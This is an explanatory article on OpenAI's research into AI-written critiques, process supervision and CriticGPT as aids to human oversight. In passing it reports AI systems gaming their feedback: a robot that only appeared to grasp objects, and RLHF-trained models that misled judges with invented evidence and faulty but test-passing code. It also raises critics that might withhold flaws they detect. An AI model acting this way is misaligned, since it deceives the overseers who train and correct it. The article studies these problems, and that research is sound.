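# OpenAI's research posts on AI-written critiques and process supervision, 2022 to 2024

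## The three posts and the problem they address

People train AI systems by judging their work, and that work is getting harder to judge. The AI company OpenAI published three research posts on this problem between June 2022 and June 2024: *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) and *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). In 2022 and 2024, OpenAI's researchers trained a language model (a system that produces text by predicting the next word) to write critiques, comments that point out a flaw in an answer, and gave them to the people doing the judging. In 2023, they asked people to mark every step of a mathematical solution instead of checking only the final answer, as was usual.

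### Training a model on human judgments

A language model that has only learned to predict text from the internet will not reliably follow instructions or tell the truth. By 2022 OpenAI's main remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the company used it to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 labelers, people paid to judge model outputs or write training data (OpenAI also calls them trainers or contractors). The labelers first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then came the steps that give the method its name:

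1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Labelers rank the answers.
3. The researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the labelers would prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

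No human reads the answers in the fourth step. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then ran the last step on about 31,000 others without human labels. Needing no labels in this step makes the method affordable. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For problems with an answer key, researchers can train a reward model to predict whether an answer is correct instead of using human rankings.

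A reward model that imitates human labelers will reproduce their blind spots. If labelers tend to miss some kind of error, answers containing that error score well, and training a model to earn high scores makes such answers more common. OpenAI had met a similar problem by 2017, when it used human judgments to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to the scene, but they could do so only because they had noticed the problem. In the 2022 post, OpenAI worried about outputs that "look good to humans but have errors we systematically fail to notice". Two years later, it called the difficulty "a fundamental limitation of RLHF" and expected it to grow, since ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler as the model improved.

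For most of this period that was more an argument than a finding. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a few months after the last of the three posts. They applied RLHF to two fairly small open models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs, and had people judge output from before and after the training. Judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Their approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of programs that worked barely changed. On the reading questions, when the reward model was trained on human judgments of that same task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. The trained models backed wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests the judges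 ran.

The judges had limited time. In the programming experiment, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest available tests instead of using a reward model learned from people, because a pilot study had shown that each judge relied on a couple of simple tests. Careful reviewers with more time would presumably do better, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the results were in the direction OpenAI had feared, even though nobody had set out to train a misleading model.

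*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the first post, presents its work as part of scalable oversight. The term refers both to the problem of giving AI systems good feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge and to the methods for solving it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the third post, uses the term for a field that trains models to help people judge correctly.

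### Why checking might be easier than producing

All three projects assume that checking a piece of work takes less skill or effort than producing it. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment and the only person to co-write all three papers, writes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one. RLHF already depends on this assumption, because a labeler who could not write a good answer may still be able to rank answers written by other people or a model.

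Critiques apply the same idea a second time. Saunders and colleagues assume that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer itself. A reviewer might miss a bug in a long program but confirm it quickly once somebody points to the line. Labelers in the mathematics project had a similar advantage, since they only had to say whether each written step followed, not find the solution.

The premise has exceptions, and Leike lists several. Signing your name is easier for you than verifying your signature is for someone else. Encrypting a picture of a dog is trivial, but recognizing that encrypted data contains a picture of a dog is very hard. Two others are much more relevant to supervising AI. If a reviewer suspects that a program is malicious and won't risk running it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. An answer designed to get past the checker is also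 harder to check than one containing an honest mistake.

That last exception is a problem for the approach, because RLHF with fallible labelers can itself produce answers of that kind. In the reading task described above, Wen and colleagues found that people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing between the two options. Checking was no longer easy, at least for people with little time and no help. The work on critiques investigates whether help can make it easy again.

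In the 2022 post, OpenAI calls such help "an important pillar of our alignment strategy", where alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. It traces the idea to two proposals from 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling, in which people train an AI system on a simpler task, use it to help them judge a system doing a harder task, and repeat the procedure with the new system as the helper.

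Critiques are a small part of both debate and recursive reward modeling. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on vacation, in which one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first system points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service exists. The judge does not have to think of the passport problem, only to recognize that it matters and consider the reply. In recursive reward modeling, the critic is a helper rather than an opponent. Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a fantasy novel, with assistants that summarize the plot and check the prose so that the user can judge the book without reading all of it.

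According to Saunders and colleagues, a simple debate trains a model to give answers against which no critique holds up before a human judge. Recursive reward modeling trains it to give answers in which a person finds no flaw after seeing the critiques. Neither scheme is guaranteed to work. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question. For recursive reward modeling, Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next system it helps to train.

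### The posts and their papers

Each post summarizes a much longer paper. For the 2023 post, that paper is *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). The 2024 post introduced CriticGPT, a version of the language model GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code.

| Date of post | Paper | Task | Who gives the feedback | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 13, 2022 | Saunders and colleagues | Summarizing one aspect of a text | Labelers, who write example critiques and later judge summaries with the model's critiques in front of them | People find more flaws in a summary when they see the model's critiques |
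| May 31, 2023 | Lightman and colleagues | Solving mathematics problems | Labelers, who mark each step of a solution; for comparison, an answer key | Feedback on each step beats feedback on the final answer, so the safer method also performs better |
| June 27, 2024 | McAleese and colleagues | Reviewing code written by ChatGPT | Labelers, who plant bugs in the code and rate critiques of it | People review code better with CriticGPT's help than without it |

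Both versions are public, so a reader can compare what OpenAI told a general audience with what its researchers told their peers. For example, the post mentions debate as part of the strategy but omits a small test of the idea that Saunders and colleagues report in an appendix. They tried to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, using their own summaries. Scoring a summary by the strongest critique the model could find never worked as well as asking the model directly whether the summary was flawed. They conclude that a naive two-step debate would probably do worse than ordinary RLHF on this task, but warn that their scorer may have favored nitpicks and that larger models might change the result.

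A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before or within its answer. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line, which let labelers mark the steps separately. Marking each step matters in mathematics because one bad step can ruin a long solution, and because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

Best-of-N improves a model's answers without further training. Researchers sample N answers to one question, rank them with a scorer such as a reward model, and keep the top one. If a model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, a perfect scorer choosing among several hundred samples would usually find a correct solution. Because the result depends heavily on the scorer, best-of-N can also be used to test scorers. Lightman and colleagues compared their reward models this way, counting how often the top-ranked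 solution was correct. Best-of-N also gives a preview of what RLHF might do with the same scorer, using less compute than RLHF training. A larger N makes the samples more likely to include a good answer, but also a bad one that the scorer overrates.

### OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research

Ten weeks after the first post, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, explained the purpose of the critiques. They described three lines of work: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. Recursive reward modeling was their main approach to the second, and the critique model was one of their examples. They did not expect RLHF alone to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for the highly capable general-purpose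 AI it hopes to build.

The third line of work was the long-term goal. OpenAI thought a permanent solution to alignment was probably very difficult to find, so it aimed for an AI system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people can, with human researchers increasingly reviewing its work. OpenAI believed that alignment research, too, is substantially easier to evaluate than to produce, and this goal depends on that premise much more than the other two lines do. That smartphones are easier to compare than to design is weak evidence for it. OpenAI acknowledged that AI assistance might amplify subtle biases in the assistant, and that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

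In July 2023, five weeks after the post on mathematics, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to carry out the plan. Its leaders were Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, who had both co-written the mathematics post. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. It would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and scalable oversight was to provide the training signal on tasks too hard for people to evaluate.

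The team lasted ten months. Axios reported on May 17, 2024, in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, that the team no longer existed as a separate group and that both its leaders had left that week. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and criticized the company for investing too little computing power in the problem. OpenAI said its research teams would absorb the work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do", and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

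The CriticGPT paper came out six weeks later. McAleese and colleagues credit it to "the superalignment scalable oversight team", and a footnote marks Leike's contribution as work done while at OpenAI. In the accompanying post, OpenAI said it planned to scale the work and put it into practice. By then, many of the people who had built this line of research were leaving. The departures Fortune (2024) listed in August included Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills, who had worked on the 2022 paper, and Yuri Burda and John Schulman, who had worked on the 2023 paper.

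## Critiques of summaries: an experiment with and without AI help

The task in the 2022 study was to summarize one aspect of a text, which people can already do fairly well. Labelers read short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, wrote requests such as "Summarize the story's setting", and answered each in at most a paragraph. Saunders and colleagues collected over 6,000 of these summaries and trained a model to imitate them. The model then wrote summaries, and labelers pointed out the flaws and wrote improved versions. A newer model learned from those examples to write critiques. Labelers marked its critiques as helpful or not, and these ratings became training data too.

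One example in the paper is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself. It ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the video game setting, and the revised summary adds "in the video game Minecraft". A reader who skims the story could easily miss the setting, but anyone can confirm it from the last line.

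The final model could write a summary, estimate the probability that a summary was flawed, write a critique, estimate whether a critique was helpful, and revise a summary with or without a critique. Saunders and colleagues trained one model for all these tasks so that the critic would be as capable as the summarizer it was checking. They trained it only to imitate human examples, without reinforcement learning, so the critic was unlikely to raise a point that no labeler would have thought of.

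### The experiment

Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote an honest one and a misleading one whose flaw was meant to be serious but hard to spot. Six other labelers, who had not seen the text before, then looked for flaws. Each summary went to two of them, one working without help and one with up to eight critiques from the model. The critiques appeared in order of the model's own estimates of their helpfulness, and labelers could adopt one with a click and edit it.

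The researchers used longer texts than those in training because they wanted a larger effect. They set no time limit but told labelers to read only as much as they needed to write their critiques. Both choices probably made the model's help more valuable than it would have been to someone who had read a short text closely.

Labelers with AI help produced about 50% more critiques without spending noticeably longer on each summary. Most of their critiques came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted labelers found, which implies that they wrote fewer of their own.

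| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of critiques of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |

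More critiques and lower ratings don't show that labelers were judging better, because a person who sees eight complaints about a good summary may accept some of them and rate it lower. The planted flaws help to show whether judgment improved, since the labelers who planted them had written down what was wrong. Those labelers checked whether others had found the planted flaw, and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

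The share of valid critiques also matters, because a labeler who accepted everything would also have picked up the planted flaw whenever the model mentioned it. That share hardly fell. Accepting all of the model's critiques would presumably have lowered it, since labelers in a separate comparison found them substantially less helpful than human ones. Labelers therefore seem to have chosen among the critiques rather than accepting them all. They still made mistakes, as the figures imply that invalid critiques rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

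The ± figures are one standard error, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. If the two errors are independent, the 18-point rise in planted flaws found is about two and a half standard errors. That is decent evidence for an effect, but its size is still quite uncertain. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Across the experiment, most of the additional critiques concerned minor flaws, usually omissions, but critiques of major and critical flaws also increased.

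In the post, OpenAI reported that people with AI help found "50% more flaws" in model-written summaries. "Critiques" would have been more accurate than "flaws", since nobody had an independent record of what was wrong with those summaries.

RLHF depends on comparisons between answers rather than lists of flaws, and Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people make those comparisons. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the truth and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement. Model-written critiques produced a small improvement that was within the noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment because detecting an effect took too much labeling. This result is in an appendix but not in the post. It weakens the case that the 2022 critiques would have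 improved RLHF, as opposed to making labelers more thorough.

### Larger models and revised summaries

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labelers found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% for the worst. The larger models were still better at critiquing their own work, which is an encouraging sign that critics could keep pace with the systems they check. However, the trend was less consistent on artificial tasks. The researchers saw no strong reason to consider it fundamental and did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning.

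The researchers also had the models revise their own summaries, either directly or by writing a critique first and then addressing it. Both methods improved the larger models' summaries but did little for the smaller models'. Starting from a critique appeared to work better than rewriting directly, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful.

Writing several critiques takes extra computing power that could instead be used to write several direct revisions. When the researchers had the model write eight direct revisions and keep the one it rated least likely to be flawed, the results were as good as those from using critiques, and possibly better. OpenAI wrote in the post that good critiques lead to better improvements than no critiques, but left out this comparison. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the critiques helped more than extra attempts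 would have.

### The discriminator-critique gap

A model may correctly predict that a summary is flawed and still write a critique that misses the flaw. Similarly, most people can tell a photo of a cat from one of a dog but would struggle to explain how. The discriminator-critique gap is how much better a model is at detecting that an answer is flawed than at identifying the flaw in a critique.

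Saunders and colleagues measured it with best-of-2 selection, the smallest version of best-of-N. The model writes two answers to a question, and the researchers choose between them in two ways:

1. They keep the answer that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
2. They have the model critique both answers, ask a person how valid and severe each critique is, and keep the answer with the less damaging critique.

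They then measure how often each method's choice beats an ordinary answer from the same model, counting a tie as half a win. A perfect chooser would score 75%, because an answer picked at random from the pair would be the better one half the time, which counts as a tie. If the first method scores higher than the second, the gap is positive, which means the model's prediction contains information about quality that its critiques did not convey to the person.

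For summaries, the gap was positive and about the same at every model size. The researchers also used four artificial tasks in which a program could check both answers and critiques. The gap was positive for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words, and answering multiple-choice reading questions from the RACE dataset.

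The second method has an advantage, since the model can guess at a flaw and the person or program will reject a wrong guess, while nobody checks the model's prediction in the first method. A negative gap therefore does not mean that the model could explain more flaws than it could detect. A positive gap is also ambiguous. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler often makes mistakes, without having noticed any particular mistake.

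In the post, OpenAI wrote that models were better at discriminating between their own good and bad answers than at critiquing them, and that the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. This was true of summaries, but OpenAI did not mention that the gap was reversed on some other tasks and may have been shrinking with model size on most of the artificial ones. OpenAI described the gap more pessimistically in the post than in the paper, though it described revision more optimistically. The emphasis on summaries is defensible, because the researchers expected the gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

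The gap matters most if a model might withhold flaws it has detected. Suppose an answer contains a serious error, but the model's critique mentions only a spelling mistake. The labeler corrects the spelling and approves the answer. Training on such approvals would reward answers whose flaws the critic does not reveal, whether or not deception is involved. Saunders and colleagues thought that a model that could explain to people what was wrong with each of its poor answers would plausibly be a substantial step toward solving the technical side of alignment. McAleese and colleagues studied the gap again in 2024, using critiques of code.

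On much harder material, too, models can detect that a solution is flawed without identifying the error. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and several specialist fields, including law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Experts had either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its errors. The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. Models had the most trouble with arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these arguments, and human experts in 26%. The datasets test critics rather than the people who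 would use their critiques, but they provide known errors, which the summarization study mostly lacked.

### Harder tasks and the people who judge them

Saunders and colleagues called their results a proof of concept. Judging a summary took people about ten minutes at most, so help had little room to make a difference, and success on an easy task might not carry over to a hard one. Apart from the planted flaws, the researchers had no reliable way to tell which summaries and critiques were good. Labelers comparing two critiques agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when comparing two summaries, which is some evidence against the premise that critiques are easier to judge than answers. The approach also assumes that somebody can put the flaw into words, and the researchers thought that problems a model cannot articulate might be a core difficulty of alignment.

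Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) ran a direct test on harder questions in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They gave university graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese mathematics and English exams. Some answered alone, some saw two answers from an AI model, some judged AI critiques of those answers, and some judged critiques of the critiques. The table shows the percentage of questions people got right with a smaller and a larger version of the same model.

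| Exam and model | Alone | AI answers | AI critiques | Critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

The researchers found this promising because people judging the AI's work usually did better than the AI had done at the previous stage. But most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques changed accuracy by between −3 and +8 percentage points. The sets appear to have had 64 questions each, so the largest change amounts to five questions.

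Other studies have looked at what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 people judge GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Everyone knew that the answers were usually right, and everyone had about 20 minutes per question for online research. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, rather than a critique of the answer. The guidance did not help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, while accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after the research. Several people explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

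The quality of the guidance was part of the problem. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer. A better critic might have helped more, but a persuasive assistant can also do harm. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) ran a fact-checking experiment limited to cases where the AI was less confident, and found that people who saw a wrong verdict from the AI, together with its evidence and reasoning, did worse than with no help.

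Reviewing scientific papers is closer to the difficult, open-ended work that OpenAI had in mind. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at the AI conference AAAI. Respondents valued the AI reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but complained of nitpicking, excessive length and misreadings. Readers need expertise to tell a good criticism from a misreading, and even scientists may lack it. One expert quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) repeatedly accepted an AI's criticisms as reasonable while admitting to not being an expert in the procedure at issue.

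Shared critiques might also make reviewers' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people who worked from the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial was too small to show whether the critique improved their judgment or anchored it.

Noticing an error is also not enough if the person leaves the score unchanged. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21% of the time) than when it was right (17%). In RLHF, the reward model would learn from those ratings.

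## CriticGPT: tests on planted and natural bugs, and a reviewer in daily use

Researchers who tested critiques of summaries could rarely be sure what was wrong with a summary. McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem with CriticGPT by having labelers add the flaws themselves. Each labeler edited Python code written by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The labelers had access to an AI critic, and the researchers asked for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for the research team.

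The same labeler then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the labeler's own description. They also rated whether each critique included the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, and whether it contained nitpicks or nonexistent bugs. Having a bug description to refer to made critiques easier to judge, and labelers agreed with each other more often when they had one. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

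The remaining steps were standard RLHF, which had not been used to train the 2022 critic. The researchers trained a reward model on the labelers' overall rankings, then used it to train a GPT-4 model to write critiques.

One of the paper's examples is a request for a Python function that opens files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir", which would also allow "/safedir_private/passwords.txt", a file in a different directory. CriticGPT pointed this out, and noted that a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, could also get past the check. It recommended a function that compares whole directory names. That would fix the first problem but not the second, because the path of a link inside "/safedir" would still pass the check.

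OpenAI included this comment in the post. The full critique, in the paper's appendix, also lists as a problem that the code opened the file in read-only mode, which "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". Read-only access is, if anything, safer. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other issues in this code.

### Missed bugs and invented bugs

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to catch a real bug, but also more likely to report a false one. Recall is the share of real bugs that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its claims that are true. After RLHF alone, CriticGPT favored precision over recall. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

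The researchers therefore added a search, which works as follows:

1. They force the model to begin by quoting a passage of the code, and sample four critiques that continue from there.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the best two survive.
3. They force the model to extend each survivor by quoting and discussing another passage, again sampling four versions of each.
4. They keep the best two of these eight and repeat, for four rounds in all.

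The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, so the total is 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28. The researchers then choose among all 28 by adding a bonus for length to each score:

final score = reward model score + bonus × number of highlighted passages

Suppose a critique with two highlighted passages scores 1.0 and one with four scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 1.2 against 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one ranks higher, at 1.5 against 1.4. A larger bonus therefore leads the critic to find more bugs but also to invent more, and the researchers can change the bonus without retraining the critic. They tried four settings, which gave between two and five passages on average, and used the one that averaged four for their main results. They did not know which setting would be best for RLHF, because finding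 out would have required collecting separate data and training a separate model for each one, which was too expensive.

### Results on natural bugs

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more planted bugs than the labelers did. The labelers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the labelers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software library or the bug was hard to spot.

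CriticGPT had been trained mostly on planted bugs, so natural ones were a fairer test. The researchers took these from ChatGPT answers that an earlier labeler had rated poorly and identified a clear problem in. These bugs are realistic but relatively easy to catch, since a person had already found each one. New labelers reviewed the code either from scratch or starting from a critique written by CriticGPT. Other labelers then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

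| Comparison on natural bugs | How often labelers preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over people without help | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 |
| People with CriticGPT over people without help | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 |

Even 95% intervals would exclude 50%, the result expected if labelers had no preference.

At the top of the post, OpenAI wrote that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". As OpenAI explained further down, this means that labelers comparing an assisted critique with an unassisted one preferred the assisted one about 60% of the time. The figure is not the share of code that reviewers judged correctly or of bugs they found. The 63% figure is also easy to misread, because in the post it describes CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT, while in the paper's abstract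 it describes the advantage of model-written critiques over human ones. Both are correct, since 62.7% and 62.8% both round to 63%.

Labelers liked critiques written by people with CriticGPT's help no better than CriticGPT's own. The difference between 60.4% and 62.8% is within the margin of error, and the assisted critiques were no more comprehensive. People mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them or keeping them unchanged, and less often editing them or adding their own. As a result, the assisted critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but still more than those of people working alone. The text of OpenAI's post mentioned only the improvement over CriticGPT, though an accompanying chart included unassisted people. The post also acknowledged that labelers sometimes make mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

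### Rechecking "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer indicated that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When other labelers re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

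The 24% and 6% figures don't show that critiques made people four times as likely to notice a serious problem, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic flagged one answer in four, 24% of the flagged answers would be 6% of all the answers, which is what people found without help. A fair comparison would have had a second group of people review the flagged answers without the critiques.

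The reviewers may also have been persuaded by critiques that only sounded convincing. The experiment is better evidence that a critic can identify which answers labelers should recheck. That would be valuable in itself, because a company with a very large training set can't pay people to read all of it twice. The reward model helped here too. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques it scored highly, they found more real problems and fewer invented ones.

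### A test with known answers

RLHF relies on people to choose the better of two answers, but none of these experiments measured how often they chose correctly. McAleese and colleagues tried to measure this with competition programming problems, where tests show whether a solution works. The version of ChatGPT they used rarely solved the hard problems, so they sampled solutions to each one until they had one that passed and one that failed. Labelers then had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code.

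Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques did not help significantly. The researchers described the results as "broadly negative" in an appendix, and OpenAI left them out of the post.

The test was hard for the critic because the researchers used an early version without the search and showed labelers only one critique of each solution. They suspected that the critic failed because they had used far more computing power to find the solutions than to criticize them. The finished CriticGPT might have done better, and a current model very probably would. But Saunders and colleagues had also found no clear benefit in 2022 from using the model's critiques to help people compare two summaries. In both projects, critiques helped people write longer lists of flaws, but the researchers could not show that critiques helped people choose the better answer.

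The argument for using critiques in RLHF also depends on the assumption that if labelers catch more bugs, training on their data will produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues state this assumption openly but did not test it, because they considered the test too expensive. They would have had to train one model on judgments from people with critiques and another on judgments from people without them, then compare the code the two models wrote.

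They also said the assumption might be false, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones. When labelers make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out across a large dataset. If they all rely on the same critic, they may all make the same mistake, and the reward model will learn it.

The researchers also returned to the discriminator-critique gap, the 2022 measure of whether a model can detect flaws that it fails to point out. They trained models called discriminators to predict whether a labeler had tampered with a piece of code. If critics were leaving out much of what a model can detect, a good discriminator should have recognized bugs that the critics missed. In many cases, critics instead caught bugs that the discriminators missed. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about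 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to bring out everything a model could detect, and they left the gap to future work.

### From CriticGPT to the Codex code reviewer

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was beginning to integrate similar models into its RLHF labeling pipeline. Eighteen months later, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described a different product, the code reviewer in OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Maja Trębacz, who had devised CriticGPT's search procedure, and her colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", because OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks. They were discussing reviews for working programmers, so the remark leaves open whether labelers ever used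 such critics routinely.

There is little other public evidence. OpenAI's undated statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, published after the release of its o1 model, says the company has shown that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws, "for example when training a next-generation model using RLHF". This could mean that labelers used critiques while OpenAI was training a new product, or it could refer only to the published experiments.

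In March 2026, OpenAI researchers were still describing reward models trained on millions of human judgments (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, 2026). But before GPT-5 came out in 2025, the news site The Decoder had reported that OpenAI was also relying increasingly on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates a model's outputs. Trębacz and colleagues confirm that OpenAI uses automated checks when it trains models to write code. Unlike CriticGPT, which helps a person judge an output, these checks feed their results directly into training.

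The Codex code reviewer still advises people. Programmers usually have a colleague review a change before merging it into a project's shared code. CriticGPT saw only a question and a short block of code, whereas the Codex reviewer can read the whole project and run the program. This matters because a change that looks harmless on its own may break something in another file. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the project and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

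They put precision ahead of recall, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. In their view, a comment is worth making only if this quantity is positive:

(chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worthwhile if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. A comment that could save only five minutes is never worth making, even if it is certain to be right. For the automated checks used in training, OpenAI instead prioritizes catching as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less there because no person has to read them.

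### What the usage figures leave out

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that it also reviewed every change inside the company. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, and authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the comments.

These figures show that programmers found the reviewer useful, which the 2024 experiments could not show. They are weaker evidence that it was right. A programmer may change the code because the fix is easy, especially since Codex often helps make it, and may ignore a correct comment. Trębacz said that she had several times dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. Even the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments struggled to judge those on code they did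 not maintain. This casts some doubt on the premise that a critique is easier to check than the work it criticizes.

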